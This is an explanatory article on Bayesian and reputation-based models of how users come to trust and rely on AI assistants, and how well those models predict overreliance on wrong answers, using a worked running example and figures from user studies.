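# Bayesian models of user reliance on AI assistants, and how well they predict overreliance on wrong answers

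## Trust, reliance and what a forecast has to predict

A Bayesian trust model describes mathematically how a person's opinion of a machine changes with experience. It assumes that the person estimates how often the machine is right, revises that estimate after each success or failure, and relies on the machine more when the estimate is high. Such models come from research on automation, robots and online reputation, and have more recently been applied to AI assistants, which are language-model systems such as ChatGPT that answer questions or do tasks for a user. A developer who could forecast when users will accept an answer might also be able to forecast when they will accept a wrong one, and step in. Whether the models are good enough for that depends largely on what they are used to predict.

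Suppose a user, Ana, is moving abroad and spends an evening asking an assistant ten questions about visa deadlines, tax thresholds and whether her driving licence will still be valid. Eight of the answers are right and two are wrong. She catches one error because the visa office's website gives a different date, but never learns of the other. By the eleventh question she has some opinion of the assistant, and she will either use its answer in her plans or check elsewhere. A forecaster knows what she has seen so far and wants to predict which she will do.

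### Trust, accuracy belief and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Ana's accuracy belief is narrower than her trust. It is her estimate of the probability that the assistant's next answer will be correct. Her reliance is accepting the answer or acting on it, which an observer can record without asking her.

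Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured trust, accuracy belief and reliance separately in an experiment with 240 people and a simulated assistant. For trust, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the system. For accuracy belief, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to answer correctly on the next trial. They also rated their self-confidence, meaning how likely they were to get the task right themselves. For reliance, they chose between answering and letting the AI answer.

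Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. Belief, trust and reliance can still change separately. Suppose Ana finds the visa error and her belief in the assistant's accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. If she thinks her own guess about tax thresholds has a 40% chance of being right, she will still accept the assistant's figures, so her reliance stays the same. If it is midnight and she stops looking things up, her reliance rises without any change in her beliefs. Or she might read that the company behind the assistant takes money to recommend certain relocation firms. She may then trust the assistant less, since trust in Lee and See's account rests partly on the purpose a machine serves, without changing her estimate of its accuracy on visa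 dates.

The gaps appear in data too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rated a consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still adopted its answer on 61% of final trials. Predicting what people say about an assistant is therefore not enough to predict whether they will use its answers.

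### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

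The table below groups cases by the quality of the answer and what the user does. The percentages come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

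| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance (54.2% of decisions) | Underreliance (20.8%) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance (15.3%) | Correct rejection (9.7%) |

Dividing each cell by its row total shows that people accepted about 72% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. Their final decisions were correct about 64% of the time. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been correct 75% of the time, despite overrelying on every wrong answer. Overreliance is therefore not necessarily a sign of carelessness, because accepting every answer may be the best policy available when the assistant is usually right and the user cannot tell which answers are wrong.

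The same experiment shows why an overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute for the table. Some participants saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written explanations. Participants who saw this fullest display accepted 77.4% of right answers, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the verdict, but they also accepted more wrong answers, 64.6% compared with 56.2%. Their final decisions were still more often correct, 66.9% compared with 61.8%, because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones. The evidence for the increase is weaker for wrong answers than for right ones. Acceptance of wrong answers did not differ significantly across all four displays, but with the explanation conditions pooled, showing separate verdicts lowered the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 41.9% to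 35.8% (p = 0.04).

Definitions of overreliance differ. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines it as following advice that is worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. If Ana accepts the assistant's wrong figure for the tax threshold but would have guessed just as badly without help, she has not over-relied by this definition, though she has by the one in the table. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes handing over decisions a person should not have delegated, whether or not the answer is wrong. The definition in the table has the practical advantage that a researcher can apply it without knowing what the user would have done alone.

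### How studies measure reliance

The simplest measure is delegation, in which the person chooses whether to answer or let the assistant answer. Biswas and colleagues use it because it isolates one decision, and they distinguish it from consultation, where a person collects suggestions and makes the final decision. Delegation is a limited measure of reliance on wrong answers, because a person who hands over a question before reading the assistant's answer has no chance to notice that it looks odd.

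Most studies therefore have participants answer alone, then see the assistant's answer and decide whether to revise their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this two-step design. Two measures are common. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It includes decisions people would have made without the advice, so it doesn't isolate the AI's influence. The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which people change their initial answer after seeing the advice. It reflects influence more closely, and is most informative when the person and the AI initially disagreed. To measure overreliance with either fraction, researchers must separate the cases where the advice was wrong from those where it was right.

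A person's first answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers disagree about how to classify the one in which all three are wrong. Raees and Papangelis find that the traditional approach counts it as overreliance. A newer approach, used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), excludes it and considers only cases where the first answer and the advice differed in correctness. It measures how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer keep it against wrong advice. This identifies people who gave up a right answer, but among people given wrong advice, it leaves out those who never knew the right answer. They may be the majority in ordinary use, since people tend to ask about what they do not know.

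For longer tasks, researchers plant errors in the assistant's output and count how many remain in the participant's work. This lets them know exactly which claims are false, even in free text. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided the number of errors left in a participant's summary or travel plan by the number planted.

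### From questionnaires to updating

For a long time, most studies of trust in automation gave people one questionnaire, usually at the end of the experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view and object that two people can report the same trust at the same moment while one person's trust is rising and the other's is falling. Forecasts for the next hour should differ between the two people, but a single score doesn't distinguish them. Frequent questionnaires are also impractical, because someone controlling several drones has no time to fill in a form after every alert. Guo and Yang wanted a model that could infer trust at any moment from the machine's record of successes and failures, with only occasional reports from the person.

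Their premise is that a rational person who watches a machine perform will revise their trust accordingly. Bayes' rule makes "accordingly" precise. In words: to find how probable a hypothesis is after some new evidence, multiply its earlier probability by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of seeing the evidence. As a formula, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

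$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

In Bayes' rule, the prior P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterward. A rational updater is a user who revises their beliefs by applying this rule to their prior and the evidence they have seen.

Suppose Ana begins by thinking that the assistant is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Her accuracy belief is the average, 75%. If the first answer proves correct, the probability she assigns to 90% becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6, and her accuracy belief rises to 78%. If the first answer proves wrong, that probability becomes 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.2, and her accuracy belief falls to 66%. An error moves her belief three times as far as a success because she expected a success, so an error carries more information. A sharper reaction to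 errors than to successes is therefore not enough to show that people depart from Bayes' rule.

In this example, a rational updater like Ana ends at about 68% after one success and one failure, whichever came first. Giving more weight to the latest answer is rational only if the user has reason to think that the assistant is changing.

Strictly, Bayes' rule applies to a user's belief about the assistant's accuracy, not to trust. That belief is a probability, and a given prior and series of answers determine what it should become. Trust is an attitude, so it has no correct value in this sense. Guo and Yang nevertheless apply Bayesian updating to self-reported trust, which they place on a scale from 0 to 1 and describe with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over that range. Biswas and colleagues chose accuracy beliefs because a researcher can compare them directly with the Bayesian benchmark.

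### Why assistants are harder to measure than alarms

Guo and Yang's model assumes that each task ends in success or failure and that the person immediately sees which. These assumptions fit a laboratory alarm reasonably well. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures of reliance fail for conversational assistants for several reasons. People use these assistants over many turns, so there may be no single moment of acceptance, and an early suggestion can shape how a user frames the problem long before any final answer. The output is text, and a user can accept one claim in a paragraph while doubting the next. An assistant may also argue for both of two options, and it is unclear whether a user who adopts its argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. Finally, people use the same assistant for tax questions and relationship advice, and there is often no agreed standard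 for correct relationship advice.

Their proposed remedies include tracking adoption turn by turn, comparing the user's draft with the finished text, and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct. Most studies do not yet use these measures. Raees and Papangelis note that studies rarely follow reliance over time, and that the usual tasks have a fixed right answer, with the person accepting or rejecting what the AI suggests. Forecasts about assistants therefore rest largely on experiments in which using an assistant is rather like responding to an alarm.

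Ana's evening also shows a problem with the evidence available to users. She had outcome feedback, meaning that she learned whether an answer was correct, on the visa date and perhaps on little else. If she counts every answer as right unless she caught an error, her tally is nine right and one wrong, when the truth is eight and two. Starting from the even odds above, a rational updater would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 78% from the true tally and 87% from Ana's. She would be overconfident in the assistant despite following Bayes' rule exactly, because she counted the error she missed as a success.

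### Three forecasts

The easiest thing for a model to predict is Ana's next belief, meaning the probability she would give, after the eleventh answer, that the twelfth will be right. One can score this forecast by its distance from the probability she reports. An updating rule and a record of what she has seen may be enough to make the forecast.

A user's next decision to rely on the assistant depends on how accurate she thinks it is, but also on her self-confidence, the effort of checking and how serious a mistake would be for her. A model could therefore estimate her belief about the assistant's accuracy well and still predict her decisions badly.

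For safety, the most important thing to predict is whether a user will accept the next answer if it is wrong. A model given only the assistant's track record must assign the same probability of acceptance to right and wrong answers, because the record is the same in both cases. Any difference in the user's behaviour has to come from the question, the answer itself or what she already knows. In the used-car experiment, people accepted 69.5% of the advice overall. Using that figure as the forecast for every case would have been about 3 points too low for right answers and 8 points too high for wrong ones. The overestimate for wrong answers is larger but easier to overlook, because a good assistant gives few wrong answers. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a model could mispredict every response to a wrong answer and still predict 95% of the user's decisions correctly.

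## The Beta-binomial updating rule

When Ana updated her belief by Bayes' rule, she considered only two possible accuracies, 90% and 60%. A more realistic user would allow for any accuracy between 0 and 100% and consider some more likely than others. The Beta-binomial model represents this belief as a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The distribution's curve is higher at accuracies Ana finds more plausible. Updating the curve only requires counting the assistant's right and wrong answers.

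### A belief as a count of answers

Call the assistant's true accuracy θ. The height of the Beta(a, b) curve at θ is proportional to

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$$

If the accuracy is θ, the next answer is right with probability θ and wrong with probability 1 − θ. Bayes' rule multiplies Ana's Beta(a, b) prior by the probability of what she saw. The division in Bayes' rule only rescales the curve, so she can ignore it. After a right answer, the curve is proportional to θ^a(1 − θ)^(b−1), which is Beta(a + 1, b). After a wrong answer, it is Beta(a, b + 1). Ana therefore adds one to a for each right answer and one to b for each wrong answer.

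The mean of the curve, a/(a + b), is also the probability that the next answer will be right. Wagenmakers calls this result the "beta prediction rule" in *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*. Ana's accuracy belief is therefore a/(a + b). The starting total a + b is her prior strength, because she behaves as if she had already seen that many answers. Biswas and colleagues call this total a "stickiness" parameter.

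Suppose Ana starts with Beta(7, 3), as if she had already watched the assistant get seven questions right out of ten. Her estimate of its accuracy is 0.70. One right answer raises it to 8/11, or 0.727, and one wrong answer lowers it to 7/11, or 0.636. Four right answers in a row would raise it from 0.70 to 11/14, or 0.786, and four wrong ones would lower it from 0.70 to 7/14, or 0.50.

Other users could also start at 0.70 and react very differently:

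| Starting belief | Prior strength | After one wrong answer | After four wrong answers | After four right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 100 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

All three users would give the same estimate if asked how accurate the assistant was. A forecaster who knows only that estimate can't tell whether four errors will leave a user doubtful or hardly affect her.

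Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, write the updated belief in terms of the prior strength S and the starting belief p₀. After c correct answers and f failures it is

$$\frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

This is a weighted average of the starting belief and the success rate the user has seen. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, shows that after n answers the starting belief has weight S/(S + n) and the observed rate has the rest. After Ana's ten questions about moving abroad, the two have equal weight. If she had noticed both errors, she would have seen a success rate of 0.80 and ended the evening at 0.75, halfway between that rate and her starting belief of 0.70. After 90 answers, her starting belief would have a tenth of the weight.

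Two users who see the same long record will therefore end up with similar estimates wherever they started, but this can take many answers. The user with Beta(70, 30) needs 100 answers to move halfway from the prior mean to the observed accuracy, so for someone who asks ten questions in an evening, the prior may matter more than the assistant's answers. The textbook also describes priors that evidence can never overcome, because they give some values a probability of exactly zero. Someone who is certain that the assistant is right at least 90% of the time will still think so after fifty errors in a row. A Beta distribution can't represent this user, because it leaves some probability everywhere between 0 and 1, but it can approximate them with a very large prior strength.

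### Two predictions to test

Researchers can test the rule without knowing a user's prior, because it constrains how any user's belief should move. Let m be the belief and let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The t-th answer changes the belief by

$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - m_{t-1}}{S + t}$$

Ana closes one eleventh of the gap between her belief and the first outcome, one twelfth of the gap for the second outcome, and so on. This share shrinks with every outcome, so when the outcomes are alike, each one moves her belief less than the last. Four wrong answers in a row lower her belief by 6.4, 5.3, 4.5 and then 3.8 percentage points. A wrong answer that follows a right one can still move her belief further than the right one did, because she expected it less.

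Guo and Yang chose the Beta distribution partly for this property, since earlier work had found that trust in a machine stabilizes with repeated use. The property is easiest to test early on, when each answer changes the user's belief more. After about 90 answers, with Ana's belief near 0.88, another success would raise it by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, and an error would lower it by less than one point. If she reports her belief in whole percentages, her report might not change.

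As with Ana's two possible accuracies, only the counts of right and wrong answers matter, not the order of the answers. Suppose two users start at Beta(7, 3). One sees two wrong answers followed by eight right ones, and the other sees the eight right ones first. The first user's belief drops to 0.58 and then climbs to 0.75, while the second user's climbs to 0.83 and then drops to 0.75. A researcher can test this by showing each sequence to a different group and checking whether the groups' final beliefs match.

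The textbook's proof that the order of outcomes doesn't matter covers every Bayesian model in which the outcomes are independent once the accuracy is fixed. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor per outcome, and the factors can be multiplied in any order. If the two groups saw the same outcomes in different orders and formed different beliefs about the assistant's accuracy, replacing the Beta distribution with another one won't explain the difference. Either people are not updating by Bayes' rule, or they think the assistant is getting better or worse.

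The order of right and wrong answers affects a rational updater's belief during the session, even though both users finish with the same belief. The user who saw the errors first had a belief of 0.70 when the first wrong answer arrived, while the other user had a belief of 0.83. If people rely more when their belief is higher, the other user was more likely to accept their first wrong answer. The rule thus predicts the most overreliance on errors that follow a run of correct answers.

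### Weighting failures more than successes

In the basic rule a success and a failure each add one to a count. Earlier studies of automation had found that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, so Guo and Yang let the counts grow at different rates. A success adds a weight w_s to a, and a failure adds a weight w_f to b. After n_s successes and n_f failures the belief is

$$\frac{a + n_s w_s}{a + b + n_s w_s + n_f w_f}$$

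If Ana starts at Beta(7, 3) and counts each failure two and a half times, one wrong answer lowers her estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.56, compared with 0.64 under the basic rule. A right answer instead would raise it to 0.73 under either rule.

Even when failures and successes carry equal weight, Ana's first failure shifts her estimate 2.3 times as far as a first success would, because she expected a success. This ratio is a/b, or 7/3. With the heavier weight on failures, it is about five.

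The weights make the most difference in the long run. Suppose the assistant is right with constant probability r. After many answers, say n, there are about rn successes and (1 − r)n failures. The starting counts a and b become negligible, n cancels, and the belief approaches

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

Guo and Yang illustrate their rule with w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. Only the ratio of the weights affects the limit, so Ana, with weights of 1 and 2.5, would settle at the same value. If the assistant were right 60% of the time, she would settle at 0.38.

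More experience does not correct this. A user with a strong prior learns slowly but gets there eventually, whereas a user who weighs failures more heavily becomes surer and surer of the wrong figure. She never becomes calibrated unless the assistant is always right or always wrong. For the same reason, the weighted rule is no longer Bayesian updating about accuracy in the strict sense, since Bayes' rule gives no licence to count one error as two and a half. (Guo and Yang also use Bayesian inference in a different place, to estimate each person's weights from that person's ratings.)

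If both weights are equal but below one, the user still becomes calibrated, but later. Counting every answer as half an answer has the same effect as doubling the prior strength, so a researcher can't tell these two users apart by their beliefs.

In Guo and Yang's drone study, most participants weighted failures more heavily than successes. If the same is true of users of AI assistants, and they see every outcome, they should underestimate the assistant and reject too many correct answers. The weighted rule could explain overreliance only if users weighted successes more heavily or didn't see all the failures.

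### A rule with a fixed learning rate

Psychologists who study learning by association have long used a simpler rule, the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learner moves a constant fraction λ of the way from the current belief to the latest outcome:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \lambda\,(x_t - m_{t-1})$$

The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same form as the Beta step, with λ in place of 1/(S + t). *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner who starts with a Beta(1, 1) belief and one who uses a Rescorla-Wagner rule with rates of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on always hold the same belief. This partly answers the objection that Bayesian updating is too complicated for people to do in their heads, because here a person needs only a current estimate and a count of the outcomes so far.

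A rule with a constant learning rate gives different predictions from the Beta-binomial rule. Suppose two users start with a belief of 0.70 that the assistant will be right, then see 20 right answers in a row. The user with a Beta(7, 3) prior reaches 27/30, or 0.90, while a user with a fixed rate of 0.18 reaches 0.99. Both then see one wrong answer. The Beta user drops to 27/31, or 0.87, and the fixed-rate user drops to 0.82. If they check answers whenever their belief is below 0.85, only the fixed-rate user will check the next one.

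The value 0.18 comes from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), in which 200 people judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. Li and Steyvers fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model and centred their prior for people's learning rates near 0.18. These rates act on the log-odds scale rather than directly on a probability, so 0.18 is only a plausible value for the example.

A fixed rate gives older evidence less weight, so the order of the answers affects the final belief. The latest answer gets 18% of the weight, the one before it 15%, and the one before that 12%. After 20 answers, the starting belief has only 2% of the weight. Reputation systems do something similar by multiplying old counts at each step by a forgetting factor, a number below one.

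In the long run, a fixed-rate user's belief fluctuates around the assistant's true accuracy without converging to it. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the learning rate is 0.18, the belief averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the user has separate rates for successes and failures, the average becomes rλ_s/(rλ_s + (1 − r)λ_f), which is the weighted Beta limit with rates in place of weights. Under either rule, treating successes and failures unequally biases the belief.

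The unevenness may also depend on the assistant. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates and found that with an overconfident AI, participants' baseline trust moved faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With an underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. A user's weights measured with one assistant may therefore not hold for another.

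Which rule is better for the user depends on whether the assistant changes. Suppose it gets 90 of its first 100 answers right, and then the company replaces the underlying model and accuracy falls to 60%. A user who started at Beta(7, 3) has a belief of 0.88 at the switch. Twenty answers later, with 12 right and 8 wrong, her belief is still 0.84, while the fixed-rate user's belief would be about 0.61 on average. The Beta user's rule assumes the assistant's accuracy is constant, so she will be overconfident for a long time after the switch. Ostwald and colleagues make the general point that in a changing environment a Bayesian learner of this kind may need too much evidence to relearn, and a fixed rate can be a reasonable approximation.

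They also compared the two rules on 60 people who had to find out which of two buttons paid out more often. The Bayesian learner described 44 people better, and the fixed-rate learner described the other 16 better. But the payout probabilities stayed constant for each block of 30 presses, which suits the Bayesian learner, so the result doesn't establish which rule people follow with an assistant that its developer updates every few weeks.

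### What the basic rule assumes

The basic rule assumes that each outcome is either right or wrong, that the user sees it at once, and that the assistant's accuracy is constant. Guo and Yang list the assumption of constant accuracy first among the limitations of their own model. Ana's situation violates all three assumptions to some degree.

The accuracy of Ana's assistant may change with an update, and it also varies by subject. It might be right about driving licences 95% of the time and about tax thresholds 70% of the time. If Ana keeps one count for both, her belief will approach an average weighted by how often she asks about each, which will be too high whenever she asks about tax.

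Answers are often partly right. The assistant may correctly tell Ana that her licence is valid for a year but omit that she has to register it. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) handles a similar problem with robots by computing a numerical reward for each moment of the task and counting the moment as a success if the reward exceeds a threshold. Every moment is then either a success or a failure, but the forecast depends on where the researcher sets the threshold, and users may set it somewhere else. A researcher could instead add half a success and half a failure for a half-right answer, which keeps the arithmetic but is no longer an exact application of Bayes' rule.

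The rule assumes that the user sees every outcome, and this is the assumption that matters most for overreliance. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every trial. They argue that without this feedback, a researcher couldn't tell whether a belief changed because of the AI's performance or because the participant was unsure about the task. They also point out that in practice users can often check answers, for example by running code or following a citation.

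When users miss errors, as Ana did, the rule gives how overconfident they become. If a user notices a share d of the errors and counts the rest as successes, the success rate in her tally is 1 − d(1 − r), and with equal weights her belief converges to that number. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and she notices half of its errors, she will come to believe it is right 90% of the time. Further use makes her more certain of this figure. The errors she doesn't notice are largely wrong answers she accepted, so she counts these cases of overreliance as successes, which gives her more reason to rely on the assistant again.

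Heavier weights for failures can offset this. If the same user counts each error she notices at home two and a half times, her belief settles at 0.78, close to the true figure of 0.80. The same weight would make her badly miscalibrated in a laboratory, where she sees every outcome. To judge whether a user overreacts to errors, researchers therefore need to know how many she misses.

### Uncertainty about accuracy and scatter in reports

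Two groups of researchers use the Beta distribution for different things, which is confusing because the formulas look the same.

Biswas and colleagues use the distribution to describe the user's uncertainty about the assistant. If Ana's belief is Beta(7, 3), she is 95% sure that the assistant's accuracy is between about 40% and 93%. When a researcher asks her how likely the next answer is to be right, Ana gives the mean, 70%. Her answer doesn't show how wide the distribution is, but the researcher can infer that from how far her belief moves after the next outcome, or by asking how sure she is.

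Guo and Yang, who model self-reported trust, treat each rating as a random draw from the Beta distribution and use the mean as their prediction. Under their model, Beta(7, 3) means that Ana's next rating has an expected value of 0.70 but could easily be 0.45 or 0.90. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) uses the distribution in the same way for the ratings of 130 people working with an automated threat detector. *Learning to Lie* (2025), a study of teams that include an AI assistant, also uses the weighted rule and assumes that people "sample" their trust from the distribution.

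When the Beta distribution describes a user's uncertainty, a large total a + b means that she is confident in her estimate and slow to change it. When it describes the scatter in her ratings, a large total means that they stay close to the predicted value. A user could be slow to change her mind and still give erratic ratings, for instance because she moves the slider carelessly. A single Beta distribution can't represent both traits, since a + b determines both the speed of learning and the noise in the ratings.

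The scatter reading also implies that ratings should become steadily less noisy and eventually stop varying. The total grows with every answer, so the curve keeps narrowing, and Guo and Yang show that it shrinks to a single point in the limit. Narrowing makes sense for uncertainty about a fixed accuracy, which evidence should reduce, but there is no obvious reason why experience with a drone should make someone more precise with a rating scale.

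Neither reading accounts well for reports that stay the same. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Under the uncertainty reading, every outcome should shift the mean at least slightly, and under the scatter reading, two successive draws should almost never be identical. They suggest that some people may not have updated, while others may have rounded away a small change, and that the two cases can't be told apart from the reports alone. They recommend modelling the belief separately from how it is reported. This matters for forecasting reliance because a user whose belief has fallen from 0.74 to 0.71 may go on reporting 75% and yet start checking answers.

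## Subjective logic and reputation scores

The basic Beta rule uses outcomes that Ana saw for herself, each clearly right or wrong. Much of what she knows about the assistant is less certain. She may have checked only a few answers, some of them months ago, and a friend may have told her that it is good on visas. Computer scientists had to weigh similar evidence when they wrote software to decide which sellers, websites or other programs to trust. Two of their tools are subjective logic, which tracks how much evidence supports a belief, and the beta reputation system, which combines ratings and gives older ones less weight. Both build on the Beta distribution, so a forecaster can easily add them to a model of Ana. But they were designed for software, and people may not judge trust in a similar way.

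### Opinions

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), describes a belief about a statement with four numbers, which he calls an opinion. Take the statement that the assistant's next answer will be right. Belief (b) is the weight Ana puts on its being true, disbelief (d) is the weight she puts on its being false, and uncertainty (u) is the weight she leaves uncommitted because she has too little evidence. These three add up to one. The fourth number is the base rate (a), the probability she would give with no evidence at all. It determines how much of the uncommitted weight counts in the statement's favour when she needs a single probability:

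$$E = b + a\,u$$

Counts of outcomes convert directly into an opinion. After r right answers and s wrong ones,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is the prior weight, equivalent to the prior strength in the Beta-binomial model. The opinion corresponds to a Beta(r + 2a, s + 2(1 − a)) distribution, whose mean is the expected accuracy E.

Suppose Ana's base rate is 0.5 and she notices both errors during her evening of ten questions, so r = 8 and s = 2. Her belief is 8/12, or 0.667. Her disbelief and uncertainty are each 2/12, or 0.167. Her expected accuracy is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167, or 0.75. The table compares her with someone who has never used the assistant and someone who has seen it get ten answers right and ten wrong.

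| User | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected accuracy | After one more right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 right, 10 wrong | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ana: 8 right, 2 wrong | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A single trust score would be 0.5 for both of the first two users, although one more answer would move the newcomer's score nearly eight times as far as the other user's. The subjective logic opinion holds the same information as the two counts in a Beta distribution, so it makes the amount of evidence visible but adds no new prediction here.

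Uncertainty might also affect reliance directly. When two opinions have the same expected probability, Jøsang ranks the less uncertain one higher, citing Ellsberg's puzzle in support. In the puzzle, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, although the expected probability of each is one third. If users treat assistants the same way, they will rely less on a new assistant than on a familiar one of equal expected accuracy, and a forecast based only on expected accuracy will overestimate reliance on the new one. Jøsang's full ranking also uses the base rate as a tie-breaker, and he writes that this part still needs experiments on human judgement.

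The base rate matters most when there is little evidence. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives the example of an opinion with belief 0.4, uncertainty 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9, which has an expected probability of 0.76, compared with 0.60 if the base rate were 0.5. If Ana had heard only praise for the assistant and started from a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the accuracy she expected from it would be 40 percentage points higher before the first answer, about 7 points higher after ten answers and less than 1 point higher after a hundred. Praise therefore increases overreliance most for errors that come early.

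### A friend's report

Ana's friend Ben has seen the assistant give 16 right answers and two wrong ones, so his opinion is b = 0.8, d = 0.1 and u = 0.1. How far his report should move Ana depends on what she thinks of Ben as a source. Suppose she puts 0.5 on his being knowledgeable and honest, 0.1 on the opposite, and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Jøsang's discounting rule multiplies Ben's belief and disbelief by Ana's belief in Ben, and turns the rest into uncertainty:

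- belief: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- disbelief: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

With a base rate of 0.5, Ben expects the assistant's accuracy to be 0.85, but someone who knows only what Ben told her expects 0.675.

This discount is larger than it looks. Converted back into counts (r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u), the report is equivalent to about 1.5 right answers and 0.2 wrong ones, so Ben's 18 observations shrink to fewer than two. If Ana's belief in Ben were 0.9, they would still shrink to between eight and nine. With a belief of 0.5, his report could never count for more than two observations, however long he had used the assistant.

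The rule also treats distrust like ignorance. Under the rule, if Ana suspected that the company was paying Ben to praise the assistant, she would ignore him, just as she would ignore a stranger. Jøsang chose this interpretation and says others are possible. A real user might take paid praise as a bad sign and think less of the assistant, but the rule cannot represent that reaction.

To combine Ben's report with her own experience, Ana uses a second rule, which Jøsang calls consensus and later work calls cumulative fusion. For two opinions with subscripts 1 and 2,

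$$b = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2}$$

Disbelief follows the same pattern as belief. When both sources share a base rate, the formulas amount to adding the counts. Ana's eight right and two wrong answers plus Ben's 1.5 and 0.2 give a belief of 0.693, a disbelief of 0.160 and an uncertainty of 0.147. Her expected accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.77. Without the discount it would have risen to 0.83.

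Adding counts is valid only if the sources are independent. If Ben had been sitting next to Ana that evening, she would be counting some of the same answers twice. This is a serious limitation for a widely used product, since many people's opinions of an assistant come from the same few news stories. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), which uses fusion to combine the judgements of several annotators, notes that uncertainty tends towards zero as more opinions are added. If ten friends repeat the same review to a newcomer, and she treats their reports as independent and gives each the same value as Ben's discounted one, the accuracy she expects will rise from 0.50 to 0.85 and her uncertainty will fall from 1 to 0.11.

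The standard rules for discounting and fusion may not be the best ones, even for software. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, proposed alternatives and found that they estimated the truth significantly better. They compared computed trust, so their results don't show which rules are closer to how people think.

### Ratings and partly correct answers

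*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied the same arithmetic to online markets. After a transaction, buyer and seller rate each other. A central service adds up the ratings, discounting those from people with poor reputations, and publishes the result for the next customer. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a public score that Ana looks up before her first question.

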